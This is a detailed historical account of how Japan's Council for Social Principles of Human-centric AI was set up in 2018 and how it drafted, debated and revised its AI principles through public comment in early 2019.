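# Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI: how it was founded and how it drafted its principles, 2018–2019

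## Why the Cabinet Office set up the council, and what it was asked to do (2016 to May 2018)

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Principles) are the Japanese government's statement of how a society should use artificial intelligence. A body of ministers adopted them in March 2019. They are soft law, meaning published rules that guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court. A council of 25 people from universities, companies, research institutes and civil society drafted them. Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, set up the council with five ministries in April 2018. Its Japanese title was at first "review council" (*kentō kaigi*). The government shortened this to "council" (*kaigi*) in February 2019, when it also moved the body within the hierarchy.

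### Society 5.0 and the G7 talks

The government's plans for AI are part of a larger programme called Society 5.0. The name refers to a future society that uses AI, connected devices and robotics to grow the economy and solve social problems. It would follow the information society, which counts as Society 4.0. The idea entered policy with the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016, according to *SDGs・Society 5.0実現のための人工知能(AI)の社会実装に向けて* (2018), a proposal by JEITA, the electronics industry's association. Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's science and technology council, put people at the core of the idea and wanted everyone to take part (Harayama (2017), in *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像*).

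The Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert group at the communications ministry, defines Society 5.0 more fully in a footnote to its *報告書２０１８* (2018). The footnote describes a society that joins cyberspace and physical space so closely that people receive goods and services that fit their needs, whatever their region, age, sex or language. It calls this a "human-centred society" and refers to the government's 2016 innovation strategy. In an English document, Japan's Cabinet Office translated the same idea, from the 2017 strategy, as a "human-centric society". The adjective was therefore already in use in Japanese science policy before the G7 applied it to AI.

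Japan had also started the G7's discussion of AI. When the group's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, circulated eight draft principles for AI developers and proposed that the G7 countries lead international talks on non-binding guidelines. The others agreed, according to a ministry official's slides (Tsuchiya's *Towards AI Network Society* (2018)). In Turin on 26 September 2017, the ministers declared that they shared a vision of "human-centric A.I. which drives innovation and growth" (G7's *Making the Next Production Revolution Inclusive, Open and Secure* (2017)). An annex on "Human Centric AI for Our Societies" credited the Takamatsu meeting and cited the Japanese ministry's work on guidelines. At the council's first meeting, Nitta, the Cabinet Office official who ran its secretariat,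 pointed out that the Turin phrase was also the council's title (minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018)).

In November 2017, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy also began talks aimed at a formal recommendation on AI in 2019 or later, which led to the OECD principles of 2019. Japan would also host the G20 that year. IPA's *制度政策動向*, a white-paper chapter from a government IT agency, links the founding of the council to this growing activity abroad.

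### Who reported to whom

In 2018 the council was under the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, the government body that had drawn up a national AI strategy and a roadmap for industry in March 2017. The ministries of communications, education and economy had run that body's secretariat. In December 2017 the government added the Cabinet Office and the ministries of health, agriculture and land to strengthen central direction.

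The Cabinet Office's papers show a persistent fear of falling behind. Its execution plan of 17 August 2018, *人工知能技術戦略実行計画*, admitted that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers, business use, training, data sharing and support for start-ups. It also reported the more hopeful view that the contest over data from workplaces and other physical settings had only begun. CSIS's *Japan's AI Governance Strategy* (2025) describes Japan as having a strong tradition of industrial and innovation policy led by the economy ministry.

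A second chain of command appeared while the council was at work. The Cabinet adopted an Integrated Innovation Strategy in June 2018, and in September the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, began meeting to carry it out. The Promotion Council later adopted the Principles. A one-page chart from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *政府におけるAI等の技術革新に関する議論について*, shows an AI Strategy Expert Meeting beneath the Promotion Council. The Council for Social Principles came under that meeting only in 2019.

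### The earlier Japanese texts

The council's operating rules listed three Japanese texts for it to consult, one of which had not yet been written.

The most developed was the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI research and development, which the ministry's expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, had published in July 2017. By then the eight principles of Takamatsu had become nine: collaboration between systems, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. They applied to developers and were mildly worded. Developers should "pay attention to" whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs, and should "make efforts" to be accountable. The group said it chose soft law because the field was young and binding rules might discourage both the development and the use of AI. By the spring of 2018 it was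 writing companion principles for users, and it published ten of them in draft that July.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' association, had issued ethics guidelines in February 2017. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired its ethics committee, told the council that the guidelines were rather obvious: researchers should develop AI for the good of humanity and act responsibly. The ninth article, however, went much further by requiring AI itself to follow the guidelines.

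Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, supplied the unfinished text. Its task force on principles for using AI, which first met on 17 January 2018, covered social impact, AI as a public good, and industrial competitiveness. Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, led the task force and also became the council's vice-chair, so he was writing one of the documents the council had to consult.

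People involved in the other two texts also joined the council. Matsuo was a member, and Osamu Sudo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the communications ministry's conference, became the council's chair. The conference's first membership list, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, includes Sudo and six other future council members, one of them Matsuo. A later list, the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, adds another, Hiroshi Nakagawa. At least eight of the council's 25 members therefore joined with experience of the ministry's project.

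At their first meeting, the members also received a fourth text, which the rules had not mentioned. It was the report of the Cabinet Office's own advisory board on AI and human society, which had met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. The report mainly listed open questions rather than setting rules. The board asked whether a system could steer people's feelings and beliefs, or rank people, without their knowledge, who is responsible for an accident, and who owns what an AI creates. It also raised discrimination, the gap between people with and without access to AI, and the danger of losing control of the technology.

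### The operating rules of 25 April 2018

The six founding ministries and offices set out the council's task in six clauses, in Japan's Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (2018).

Under the first sentence of clause 1, the council was to draw up basic principles for bringing AI into society in a better way and sharing it, and the government would offer them in international discussions such as those at the G7 and OECD. Industry, academia, civil society and government were to work together to study ethics and other basic rules for AI research, development and use over the medium and long term.

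Clause 2 lists the three Japanese texts. Because of the international purpose, it also requires the council to consult foreign guidelines and, where necessary, hear from foreign companies.

Clause 3 covers membership and management. Senior officials of the Cabinet Office and of the ministries of communications, education, health, economy and land jointly convened the council. The chair of the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council picked Sudo as chair, and Sudo picked Kitano as vice-chair. As chair, Sudo called and ran the meetings, could invite outsiders, could create subcommittees and choose their members, and decided whatever the rules left open.

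Under clause 4, meetings were open to the public unless the chair judged that openness would harm someone's rights or the public interest, or saw some other need to close them. Clause 5 set the start for May 2018. Under clause 6, the Cabinet Office's science and innovation staff were to act as the secretariat, with help from one division in each of the five ministries. The rules set no deadline or voting procedure and do not specify who would adopt the finished text.

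### The 25 members

The membership leaned towards business. By the first affiliation on the official list, the chair and vice-chair included, it divides as follows.

| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | Yahoo Japan, NTT Data, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, Preferred Networks |
| Universities | 6 | University of Tokyo (4), Keio, Chuo |
| Public research institutes | 4 | RIKEN, the Institute of Statistical Mathematics |
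| Associations and civil society | 4 | Keidanren, Japan Medical Association, Japan Deep Learning Association, Rotech |
| Law firm | 1 | Nishimura & Asahi |

Kitano is in the fourth row because the list gives his Keidanren post first. If he is counted under Sony instead, companies have eleven seats. Rotech, a volunteer group that studies how technology can help older and disabled people, most clearly represented users. The list includes no trade unions or consumer organisations.

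### The first meeting, 8 May 2018

Sixteen of the council's 25 members attended its first meeting, and three others sent stand-ins. The meeting lasted two hours, and the members disagreed from the start about what the text was for.

Kitano and Matsuo argued that principles were useless unless Japan won in industry. Kitano compared the situation to an away match with Japan about 5–0 down. If Japanese firms ended up on American or Chinese platforms, he argued, they would have to follow the platforms' rules whatever Japan had written. Matsuo thought that Japan was losing and had perhaps already lost. He pointed to self-driving cars about to start in Texas and to a medical device that diagnosed diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Later in the meeting, Kitano said that in his own talks with Google and Amazon, nobody ever mentioned the OECD or the IEEE, the engineers' association that was writing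 ethics standards. He said the companies made their own rules and worried only about Chinese rivals. He did not want to ignore the international bodies, but he thought that giving them a text would not fulfil the council's duty, though the council's rules named international talks as the destination for its work.

Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, said that because Japan meant to propose the text to other countries, the council had little need to discuss whether Japan was winning the international competition and would do better to ask what humanity should consider. He added that there was more than one desirable society, and that drafting the principles once would not be enough, because some of the ministries' reports were already going out of date.

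Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, suggested a way to reconcile the two views. He conceded that Japan needed results for its industry, but said no one abroad would listen to a proposal whose stated reason was Japan's advantage. He thought the council had to find fine words that also served Japanese interests. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi argued similarly that the United States and China must both be able to agree to the text, and that it must leave Japan no worse off and preferably better off, though nobody could state this second condition openly. He wanted something as simple as the logos of the UN's development goals. Ryota Kanai, who ran the start-up Araya, thought Japan had an opportunity to contribute ideas rather than products, because Western groups wanted Asian partners and found it hard to work freely in China.

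The camps disagreed less about regulation than their tone suggested. Ohya argued that light rules made early can prevent harsh ones after an accident. He said Japan had left drones unregulated until something went wrong, then imposed strict limits that took great effort to loosen. Susumu Hirano, a product liability scholar at Chuo University, recalled a leading company that kept a household robot off the market because one accident could ruin its reputation. Kitano rejected regulation for its own sake, but he too wanted the council to avoid a repeat of what happened with drones.

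In a written opinion of 7 May, *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the deep learning company Preferred Networks distinguished three senses of "AI". The first was a general, humanlike intelligence that no one yet knew how to build. The second was information systems at large. The communications ministry's definition, software that changes its own output or program through learning, came close to this second sense, since it would cover a Japanese text-entry program that reorders its suggestions. The third was systems built with statistical machine learning. The risks differ in each case, and the company warned that principles written for one could do damage when applied to another. Matsuo also saw a practical danger that anyone who wished to evade the principles could do so as long as nobody could answer yes or no to whether Google is AI. The argument over the definition resumed later in the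 year.

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, doubted whether developers could obey the existing guidelines. Explaining a system's decisions, verifying its outputs and keeping it controllable were unsolved problems. Bias was also unsolved, because a model trained on skewed data reproduces the skew, and correcting it means training the model to reflect a world that the data do not show. Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, had similar doubts about accountability, especially where many AI systems interact, as trading programs do in sudden market crashes. He suggested using AI to monitor other AI and issue warnings.

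Kazuto Ataka, Yahoo Japan's chief strategy officer, made the most concrete proposals for the text. He wanted a ban in principle on the use of AI in weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. He also proposed a ban on sharing advanced technical findings in languages other than English, because the newest results were appearing only in Chinese. Matsuo liked this idea, but Takeda's first test was whether China would agree, and it is hard to see China agreeing to this. Ataka's third proposal was to teach data and AI as basic literacy from primary school on. His slogan, "AI-Ready planet", extended Keidanren's idea of an "AI-Ready Japan", a country that changes its organisations before it installs the technology.

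Others spoke for particular groups or uses. Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked for care with data on people with rare and genetic diseases. Noriko Kondo of Rotech had seen how much older people enjoyed smart speakers, and hoped AI might help prevent or ease dementia. Isamu Takahara of Toyota wanted the rules to serve a fixed goal, such as zero road deaths. Nakagawa and Kuniyoshi argued that people should control their own personal data, with an AI agent to help them decide who may use it, as a counterweight to the large platforms.

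Hori and Ataka objected even to the name. Hori thought "AI society" sounded like a society made up of AIs, and Ataka wanted to delete "human-centric" because anything artificial is human-made by definition. Sudo answered that the term was familiar in Europe and America, and Nakagawa agreed that people there think of AI as a tool. Nitta said the ministries had already fixed the name and would have to consent to any change. The Japanese wording stayed the same, but the English wording in the rules, "Principles of Human-centric AI society", later became "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI", which removes the ambiguity Hori had pointed out.

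Nitta announced that the council would meet roughly monthly, list the issues in the autumn and finish the principles in January to March 2019, the last quarter of the fiscal year. Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, thought this was too slow. He told the members that Japanese society is slow and cannot make decisions, and that they should finish as soon as possible and revise later. The government kept the longer timetable. Japan's Cabinet Office's *政府全体の技術戦略について* (2019) shows in outline that the government listed the principles among the AI measures of the Integrated Innovation Strategy in June 2018. The August execution plan, which drew on that strategy, set fiscal 2018 as the deadline. Under the same entry, Japan was to lead the G7 and OECD discussions with the result.

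## From discussion to draft: the meetings of June to December 2018

### June to November: from a list of ideals to an outline

At the second meeting, on 1 June, three members described what Japan would need to be ready for AI, according to minutes published by the Cabinet Office. Ataka of Yahoo Japan said, among other things, that AI skills should not be confined to a few elite laboratories and that schoolchildren should be able to tune a system themselves. He also said companies kept their data so badly that extracting it from an old system could take a month, merging it half a year and cleaning it another year.

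Ohya, the legal philosopher, started from the premise that accidents are certain to happen. Under the ordinary law of negligence, people pay for harm if they could have foreseen and avoided it but did not. Machine learning makes harm harder to foresee, because nobody can easily follow how the system reaches its output. Harm is also harder to avoid when fast systems react to one another, because a human cannot step in quickly enough. The victim then bears the loss unless the state designs a way to share it, such as compulsory insurance or liability without fault.

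Hiroshi Maruyama, a fellow at Preferred Networks, discussed his company's three senses of "AI". He was most worried about the second, information systems in general, because whoever controls the flow of data can steer what people choose. He wanted to leave humanlike general intelligence for later. Ohya objected that if the rules exempted general AI, someone would sell a product as general AI, and regulators would have to prove that it wasn't.

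At the end of the meeting Nitta, who ran the secretariat, proposed that the council work at a higher level than the guidelines ministries and associations were already writing for their own fields. It would set out shared ideals, a vision of society, and common principles for government, industry, researchers and users.

The secretariat brought a first discussion paper, listing six ideals and nine features of a desirable society, to the third meeting on 5 July. In the discussion, which Japan's Cabinet Office also published, Kanai of Araya complained that the council was about to add another list to the existing ones. He wanted a single higher idea from which the rest would follow. Kitano offered Keidanren's provisional scheme, which had happiness at the top, then opportunity, productivity and diversity, with an AI-ready society supporting all three. Hori wanted to stress diversity because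 he did not want a few large companies to dominate the world. Ataka found the paper too peaceful for a country that was falling behind. Kitano agreed about the urgency and said that ethics rules were worth having because they would let Japan compete at full strength.

The members also heard about practical work from outsiders and from one another. On 5 July, Hatori explained the Japan Medical Association's work on standardising health-check data, Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan described his company's AI tools, and Miho Naganuma of NEC reviewed international technical standards. On 31 July, the communications ministry presented its ten draft principles for using AI, and Microsoft, IBM and Google presented their own. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Nakagawa asked IBM how ordinary people would understand an AI system's explanation. IBM's Japanese technology chief cited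 a system for leukaemia specialists that shows the research papers and patents behind each suggestion. Nakagawa replied that this was transparency and that achieving understanding was harder.

The council met again on 5 September, 2 October and 6 November. At the October meeting, Nitta reported on proposals for a national AI strategy that experts including Kitano had put to ministers on 28 September. The principles were to become part of that strategy. In November the secretariat presented an outline, and members then wrote the full text.

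The first full draft, which the council discussed on 13 December, contained three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles. The principles covered human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, grouped as one, fairness, accountability and transparency. The draft drew on several sources. Much of it goes back to the July paper, which already covered literacy, privacy, security, bias, and the danger that data would collect in a few countries or companies. Hirano, the product liability scholar, had asked for accountability by name that day. Of Keidanren's three middle terms, only diversity became a value. Dignity had been the last item in the secretariat's July vision. Sudo and Takeda of Hitachi had both urged the council that month to connect its work to the UN's development goals, which the draft took up under sustainability.

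Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes of all eight meetings to trace how the Principles developed through the topics of each session. (M. Maruyama is not the council member with the same surname.) Finding out who objected to a particular phrase, and why, requires reading the exchanges themselves, especially those of the eighth meeting.

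### The Nikkei front page

Sudo opened the meeting of 13 December by discussing a newspaper article. On 27 November the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business daily, had led its front page with the council's work. Sudo said the article presented corporate accountability as the main pillar of the principles and mentioned legislation. Companies had contacted the council with concerns.

Sudo denied that he, Kitano, the secretariat or the government had any such plan. He said that the council, like the OECD, was collecting best practice and that nothing would be binding. He preferred a headline in the *Mainichi* of 8 December, which put the use of AI ahead of regulation. Still, he was pleased with the publicity and thanked the press for it.

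The denial was accurate about the text's legal status, but the draft's wording gave readers some reason to expect duties. Many of its sentences ended in "must", unlike the milder ones in the communications ministry's 2017 guidelines. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, told his colleagues that the article had shown him how outsiders would read these sentences, and that companies would see obligations where the council was stating ideals. He wanted particular care with the passages on privacy and accountability. Earlier in the meeting, Hatori had asked whether the text was like a constitution, a law or just a guideline, and whether anyone could punish a breach. Sudo had answered that it was a set of non-binding ideals from which others should write guidelines.

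### Who wrote the draft

Members had written the draft in small groups. The Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes identify many of the writers, because members explained or defended their own passages.

| Part of the draft | Writers named in the discussion |
|---|---|
| AI-Ready Society: people | Nakagawa, Hirano |
| AI-Ready Society: social systems | Ohya |
| AI-Ready Society: governance | Hori, Arisa Ema |
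| Privacy principle | Nakagawa, Ohya |
| Fair competition principle | Fukuoka |
| Innovation principle | Kuniyoshi, Satoshi Sekiguchi |
| Conclusion | Sudo, the secretariat |

Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who studies technology from a social science perspective, missed the meeting but had edited some of the text. She had heavily cut Hori's passage saying that government should act nimbly and across ministries, and had simplified the wording for general readers. Maruyama then noticed that his earlier point about "agile" government had disappeared, and Sudo agreed to restore it.

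Sekiguchi, of the public research institute AIST, sent changes to the innovation principle at three in the morning on the day of the meeting. Sudo replied with his verdict at about six, too late for the printed draft. Kitano had not yet edited anything because he thought two people revising at once would cause confusion.

### What counts as AI

The draft used "AI" to mean "highly complex information systems in general" rather than a particular technology. Maruyama had proposed this broad meaning in July, and Hori had supported him because new kinds of AI would soon make a definition based on machine learning out of date.

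Kitano accepted the wording but wanted the text to give the reasons for it. He said that no agreed definition of AI exists and that AI usually works as one part of a larger system. If the principles covered AI alone, companies would waste time arguing over whether a given product was AI. Toshio Iwamoto of NTT Data also supported the broad reading. Nakagawa was less sure. He pointed out that the IEEE uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" and wondered whether the council should include those two ideas.

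Maruyama suggested keeping the main text simple and explaining the choice in questions and answers at the end. Sudo and the secretariat agreed, and the broad wording stayed.

The council had chosen the widest sense of AI but then wrote several of its principles for a narrower one, which was close to the mistake that Preferred Networks had warned against in May. Maruyama himself complained that the draft mentioned data so often that readers would equate AI with machine learning from data. His counterexample was AlphaZero, which mastered go, chess and shogi without a data set of human games.

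### Whose human rights

The first principle in the draft was that the use of AI must not infringe the basic human rights "guaranteed by the Constitution of Japan". The secretariat had first written a list of rights that included freedom and equality. Hori replaced it with a reference to the constitution, since a list could imply that AI was allowed to infringe any right missing from it. Sudo added "of Japan" to make clear which constitution was meant.

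This was an odd result for a text meant for the G7 and OECD. Kitano also thought it might become too narrow, arguing that the idea of human rights might expand while the Japanese constitution was close to impossible to amend.

Ohya offered two replacements. The first referred to rights guaranteed by "the constitution and international norms". Readers in each country would think of their own constitution, and the human rights treaties would supply a common standard. This wording would also cover privacy, which the Japanese constitution does not list. The second was only "basic human rights". It would cause fewer arguments, because readers could decide for themselves which rights it included, but a government might then claim that preserving national unity was a human right too.

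Hori and Kitano preferred the first version. Fukuoka preferred the second because a reference to constitutions might appear to accept the flaws in bad ones, such as a failure to protect freedom of religion. He would rather have relied on universal rights, like those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

How serious his objection is depends on what "and" means. If a right counts when either the constitution or the treaties guarantee it, the treaties make up for a poor constitution. If both must guarantee it, a right missing from the constitution does not count, even if the treaties protect it. The members did not discuss this ambiguity. Sudo put off the decision and asked Hori and Fukuoka to help with the wording.

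### Release from "simple labour"

The section on people described a future society in which AI frees them from "simple labour and heavy labour" to do more creative and productive work. The phrase came from the secretariat, which had already used it in July. Nakagawa said he had kept it because he could not think of anything better.

Kitano objected that some people make their living from such work and are good at it. Ohya proposed a small change, to say that AI would free people from simple or heavy labour they did not want. Yutaka Kidawara, of the communications research institute NICT, thought this would also address the fear that AI takes jobs.

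Kitano at first accepted the revised wording but soon saw a problem with it. Much of the work would disappear whether people wanted it to or not, as software replaced simple tasks and robots took over heavy ones. Nakagawa then suggested deleting the whole phrase and going straight to "more creative and productive" work.

That would have removed the insult but left the people concerned out of the sentence. Hatori said that factory assemblers, bank clerks and some medical staff might want to work but find no job, and asked for a statement about creating new jobs. Kitano added that a person who had done simple work could not suddenly become an AI specialist, so society would have to help with the next step. Nakagawa thought the following lines, about acquiring skills, already covered this. Maruyama suggested moving the duties of institutions from the section on people to the one on social systems.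 Sudo promised to consider it, and the meeting moved on without settling the wording.

### A person's say over their data

Under the draft's privacy principle, AI systems that use personal data needed a way to ensure that the data were accurate and legitimate. The principle also required that the person concerned could be "substantially involved".

Fukuoka gave the example of targeted advertising, where a company might conclude that it could not show an advertisement unless its data about the viewer were accurate and the viewer had taken part in the process. He considered this stricter than European law, saying that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people only a right to object to automated decisions.

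Ohya, one of the text's writers, defended it. He said they had chosen "involved" over "control" or "consent" and meant something much weaker than the GDPR. A footnote allowed for collective involvement and for someone to act for a person who could not do so, such as a baby. But he conceded that the main text was bold and that the footnotes were there to soften it.

Kitano replied that people do not read footnotes, which was hard to answer. The council had to assume that the main text would circulate without them, and this was reasonable after the *Nikkei* story.

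Not all the companies wanted weaker wording. Urakawa said Sompo regarded personal data as its customers' property and was preparing internal rules close to the GDPR, with choices to opt in or out. Iwamoto preferred caution because a leak of names and addresses could ruin a Japanese company. Nakagawa said the sentence was also meant to hint at data portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere, which is in Article 20 of the GDPR. Fukuoka's comparison with Article 22 alone had therefore made European law look weaker than it was. Nakagawa proposed limiting the requirement to matters that affect privacy. Sudo asked Urakawa and Fukuoka to join the writers in revising it.

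### Explaining a system, or answering for its results

The argument over accountability was about explaining AI, the same idea that had put the council on the front page. The draft required that people be able to get an explanation, suited to the context, of matters including how the data were obtained and "the operation of the AI system".

Translation caused part of the trouble. The usual Japanese word for accountability, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means a responsibility to explain. Ohya considered it a poor translation because it leads readers to think that accountability means describing a machine's inner workings. Maruyama thought the requirement was far too detailed for a statement of principles.

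Under the draft, if a bank's machine-learning model refused a customer a loan, for example, she could ask how the system operated. Maruyama had explained in July why the bank could always answer. A deep learning program produces the same output when given the same training data, settings, random seed and input, so the bank could trace every step of the calculation. But it could answer her with millions of numbers that would not help her understand the decision.

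Ohya proposed to keep the duty to disclose that AI was in use and how the data were obtained and used. He wanted to replace the explanation of how the system worked with one of how its operator ensured that the results were appropriate. In the example, the bank would tell the customer that a model had assessed her, what data it had used, and perhaps that the bank tested the model regularly and had staff review refusals. She could understand this, and an outsider could check it. Nakagawa strongly supported the change. He doubted that anyone could explain intelligibly how a system worked, and feared that requiring it would hold back development.

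A drawback of the change is that the customer might learn everything about the bank's checks and still not know why it turned her down. Hori had just co-chaired a session on accountability at a G7 meeting in Montreal, where participants had disagreed over this question. American industry representatives resisted accountability for how AI reaches a result. Europeans accepted that outcomes mattered but did not want to ignore the process. The participants agreed that both outcomes and process needed attention.

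Sudo looked for a compromise in the history of the word "accountability", which he said began with the account books that lords used to keep track of their lands and people. In a democracy, those in power instead show their books to the public. For AI, he thought, this meant disclosing enough to earn trust, without masses of specialist data. Kitano wanted to drop the Japanese translation, write "accountability" in phonetic script and define it properly. He doubted that explanation alone would help much, since 99% of people would not understand an explanation of how their smartphones work.

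Yohei Matsuda, an economy ministry official, asked for the word "trust" to be included as the goal of accountability. Nakagawa thought it could go in the same principle, while Kitano wanted it to cover privacy, security and resilience too. By the end of the discussion, Ohya's approach had clear support, but the members had not agreed on a sentence.

### Data that are fair "as far as possible"

The same principle required the data behind an AI system to be complete and fair "as far as possible", with attention to how well they represented people and what bias they contained.

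Urakawa said that ordinary companies would hardly be able to build AI systems if the council wrote this, and the words "as far as possible" did not reassure him. If an employer gave every worker a sensor to record vital signs, some would not wear it, and the devices would leave gaps in the data.

Kidawara had the same worry about speech recognition. His institute's system could not handle every dialect, and it worked better for some ages than for others. He was concerned that if the institute added one dialect, it might have to add them all. He suggested judging fairness in relation to the service the designers had in mind. Sudo thought such wording would answer many of the companies' concerns.

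Kidawara's standard is easier to meet, but it gives the designer a lot of power. A company could design a voice service for young speakers of standard Japanese, fully meet its own aim, and leave older people in the countryside unable to use it. That would conflict with the draft's value of diversity and inclusion. No one raised the conflict at the meeting, although Tomoyuki Higuchi of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics had warned in July that bias was easy to mention and hard to deal with, because so much depends on how one samples the data.

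### From the meeting to the December draft

Some other comments concerned clarity and tone. Fukuoka doubted that foreigners would know what Society 5.0 was. Kondo, whose group Rotech works with older people, found the term "AI-Ready Society" very hard to understand, though it had entered the discussion seven months earlier. Nitta promised an explanation. The passage on dignity began with the danger of depending on AI, and Kitano asked for a more positive opening. Nakagawa added that some dependence was unavoidable, so the text should warn only against too much.

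Kitano also questioned the draft's use of two sets of principles. Its seven social principles were mainly for legislatures and government, while developers and companies were to adopt separate principles for development and use, of which the draft gave six examples. He thought the social principles already contained most of what developers needed, and that developers could simply base their own rules on them.

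Sudo, Kitano and the secretariat took charge of the final revision. They would first settle the disputed passages by e-mail with the members concerned, then send the whole text to the council for last comments. Sudo wanted to publish it by the end of December, consult the public and finish in March. He reminded the members that the prime minister had just told the G20 summit in Argentina that Japan would lead the world in this field. The draft came out at the end of December, and the public consultation followed in January 2019.

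## Public comment and the last revision: January to early March 2019

Sudo, Kitano and the secretariat settled most of the points left open on 13 December before they published the December draft. The draft protected rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international norms", which was Ohya's first version. It gave people a say over their data only where privacy was at stake. It no longer required the bank in the earlier example to explain how its model worked, only how it made sure its results were appropriate. The draft left the promise of release from simple labour out of the section on people, but kept it as a passing example under social systems.

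### Who commented

The Cabinet Office took comments from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and received 115. Eight individuals sent 23 of them, and ten organisations sent the other 92.

Nine of the ten organisations gave their names, which Japan's Cabinet Office published with the comments. Five were companies: Intel, Salesforce, IBM Japan, Fujitsu and LINE, which runs a messaging app. Three were trade associations: JEITA for electronics, the Japanese Bankers Association, and BSA, which represents software companies. The ninth was JILIS, a research institute for information law. The tenth stayed anonymous and wrote in English.

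Most of these bodies make, sell or use AI systems, and several are American or represent American firms. None is a trade union, consumer group or patients' group. The comments are therefore much better evidence of what suppliers wanted changed than of what the public thought. Public interest was evident later, in December 2025, when individuals sent 308 of the 377 comments in the Cabinet Office's one-week consultation on draft guidelines for AI research and use.

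The eight individuals who commented in 2019 raised issues that the companies mostly did not. One compared identical AI systems to passengers who all rush to the same side of a boat, and proposed new principles on diversity among systems and on runaway feedback between them. Another feared that competitors who bought the same pricing software would end up charging cartel prices without conspiring, and that competition law could hardly prevent this. The same person objected to having to give a home address to comment, and thought the requirement showed how little the Cabinet Office cared about privacy. A third wanted the government to consider a basic income.

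In its table of replies, Japan's Cabinet Office referred ten requests, wholly or partly, to the national AI strategy it was drafting separately. No request listed there as coming only from individuals changed the adopted wording.

### BSA's submission

BSA submitted its comments on the last day. The summary and full text, in English and Japanese, take up 21 pages of the published comments. BSA supported the Principles in general but asked for changes to most of them.

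Several of BSA's requests would have narrowed what the text expected of companies. BSA wanted the text to say that not all AI increases the risks of using personal data, with safeguards where AI made harm to individuals more likely. It asked the council to avoid absolute statements about AI's inability to cope with rare events and attacks. It also found the duty to give an appropriate explanation too prescriptive and suggested instead assessing what level of explanation was appropriate, which might include telling people that AI was in use.

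BSA asked Japan to remove barriers to foreign AI services, guarantee the free transfer of data across borders, and align its rules with international standards. It wanted the government to publish its non-confidential data in machine-readable form, free for anyone to use. BSA and Salesforce also recommended an independent advisory body of public and private representatives to help revise the Principles. The secretariat noted this idea as useful for future policy.

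### The move of 15 February

The day after the consultation closed, the AI Strategy Expert Meeting re-established the council as a body under it. The new name omitted the word "review", but the 25 members stayed the same.

Sugiyama, a secretariat official, explained at the next meeting that the government wanted to make the Principles its unified position. Under the Cabinet Office's new rules, the council would propose its text to the ministers of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The text's stated purpose was now to shape Japan's own AI strategy, whereas the April 2018 rules had focused on the G7 and OECD.

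The move gave the text more authority but made the members more cautious. Experts can recommend a policy the government has not yet chosen, but once ministers were due to sign the text, any sentence that conflicted with an existing law or an unsettled policy became a problem. This concern decided several of the later arguments.

### The meeting of 28 February

Kitano chaired the meeting because Sudo was away. Twelve members attended, including Kitano, and two others sent stand-ins. The absent members included Ohya, Fukuoka and Hirano, who had supplied much of the legal expertise, and Maruyama, who had proposed the broad definition of AI that several commenters now criticized.

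The meeting began with Kitano presenting the AI strategy that Keidanren had finally published on 19 February. The members also heard that Takeda had presented the council's ideas at a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December. He had told the audience there that he preferred "human-oriented" to "human-centred", because some people blame environmental damage on the habit of putting humans at the centre, but nobody at the meeting discussed this.

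Kitano then led the members through a revised text in which the secretariat had marked its proposed changes. The table compares the main decisions in the Cabinet Office minutes with the adopted Japanese text.

| Request | Decision on 28 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Call the five parts of an AI-Ready Society equally important (Intel) | Accepted | Included |
| Make clear that concentrated AI resources are not wrong in themselves (JEITA) | Accepted | Bans abuse "even if" resources are concentrated |
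| Say that not all AI raises personal-data risks (BSA) | Accepted | Included |
| Match care over data to its importance and sensitivity (anonymous) | Accepted | Included |
| Align governance across countries (JEITA, JILIS, Intel, BSA) | Accepted with edits | Included |
| Soften the statement on rare events and attacks (BSA) | Rejected | Unchanged |
| Recommend companies' existing management systems (an individual) | Rejected | Absent |
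| Leave room for human intervention (JEITA) | Rejected | Absent |
| Narrow the definition of AI (four organisations, one individual) | Left to chair and vice-chair | Breadth kept, reasons added |
| Suit explanations to the use (Fujitsu, BSA) | Agreed, wording left to e-mail | "Use" added, "must" kept |
| Let data flow across borders (BSA) | Left to chair and vice-chair | Cross-border use, no mention of flow |
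| Protect trade secrets (anonymous) | Left to chair and vice-chair | Absent |
| Open up government data (BSA) | Left to chair and vice-chair | Absent |

The members rejected several requests that the secretariat had accepted. Higuchi argued that softening the wording on rare events would weaken an important warning against trusting AI beyond its abilities. Naganuma pointed out that a reference to management systems would make readers think of the formal ISO standards and wonder whether the government planned to introduce them.

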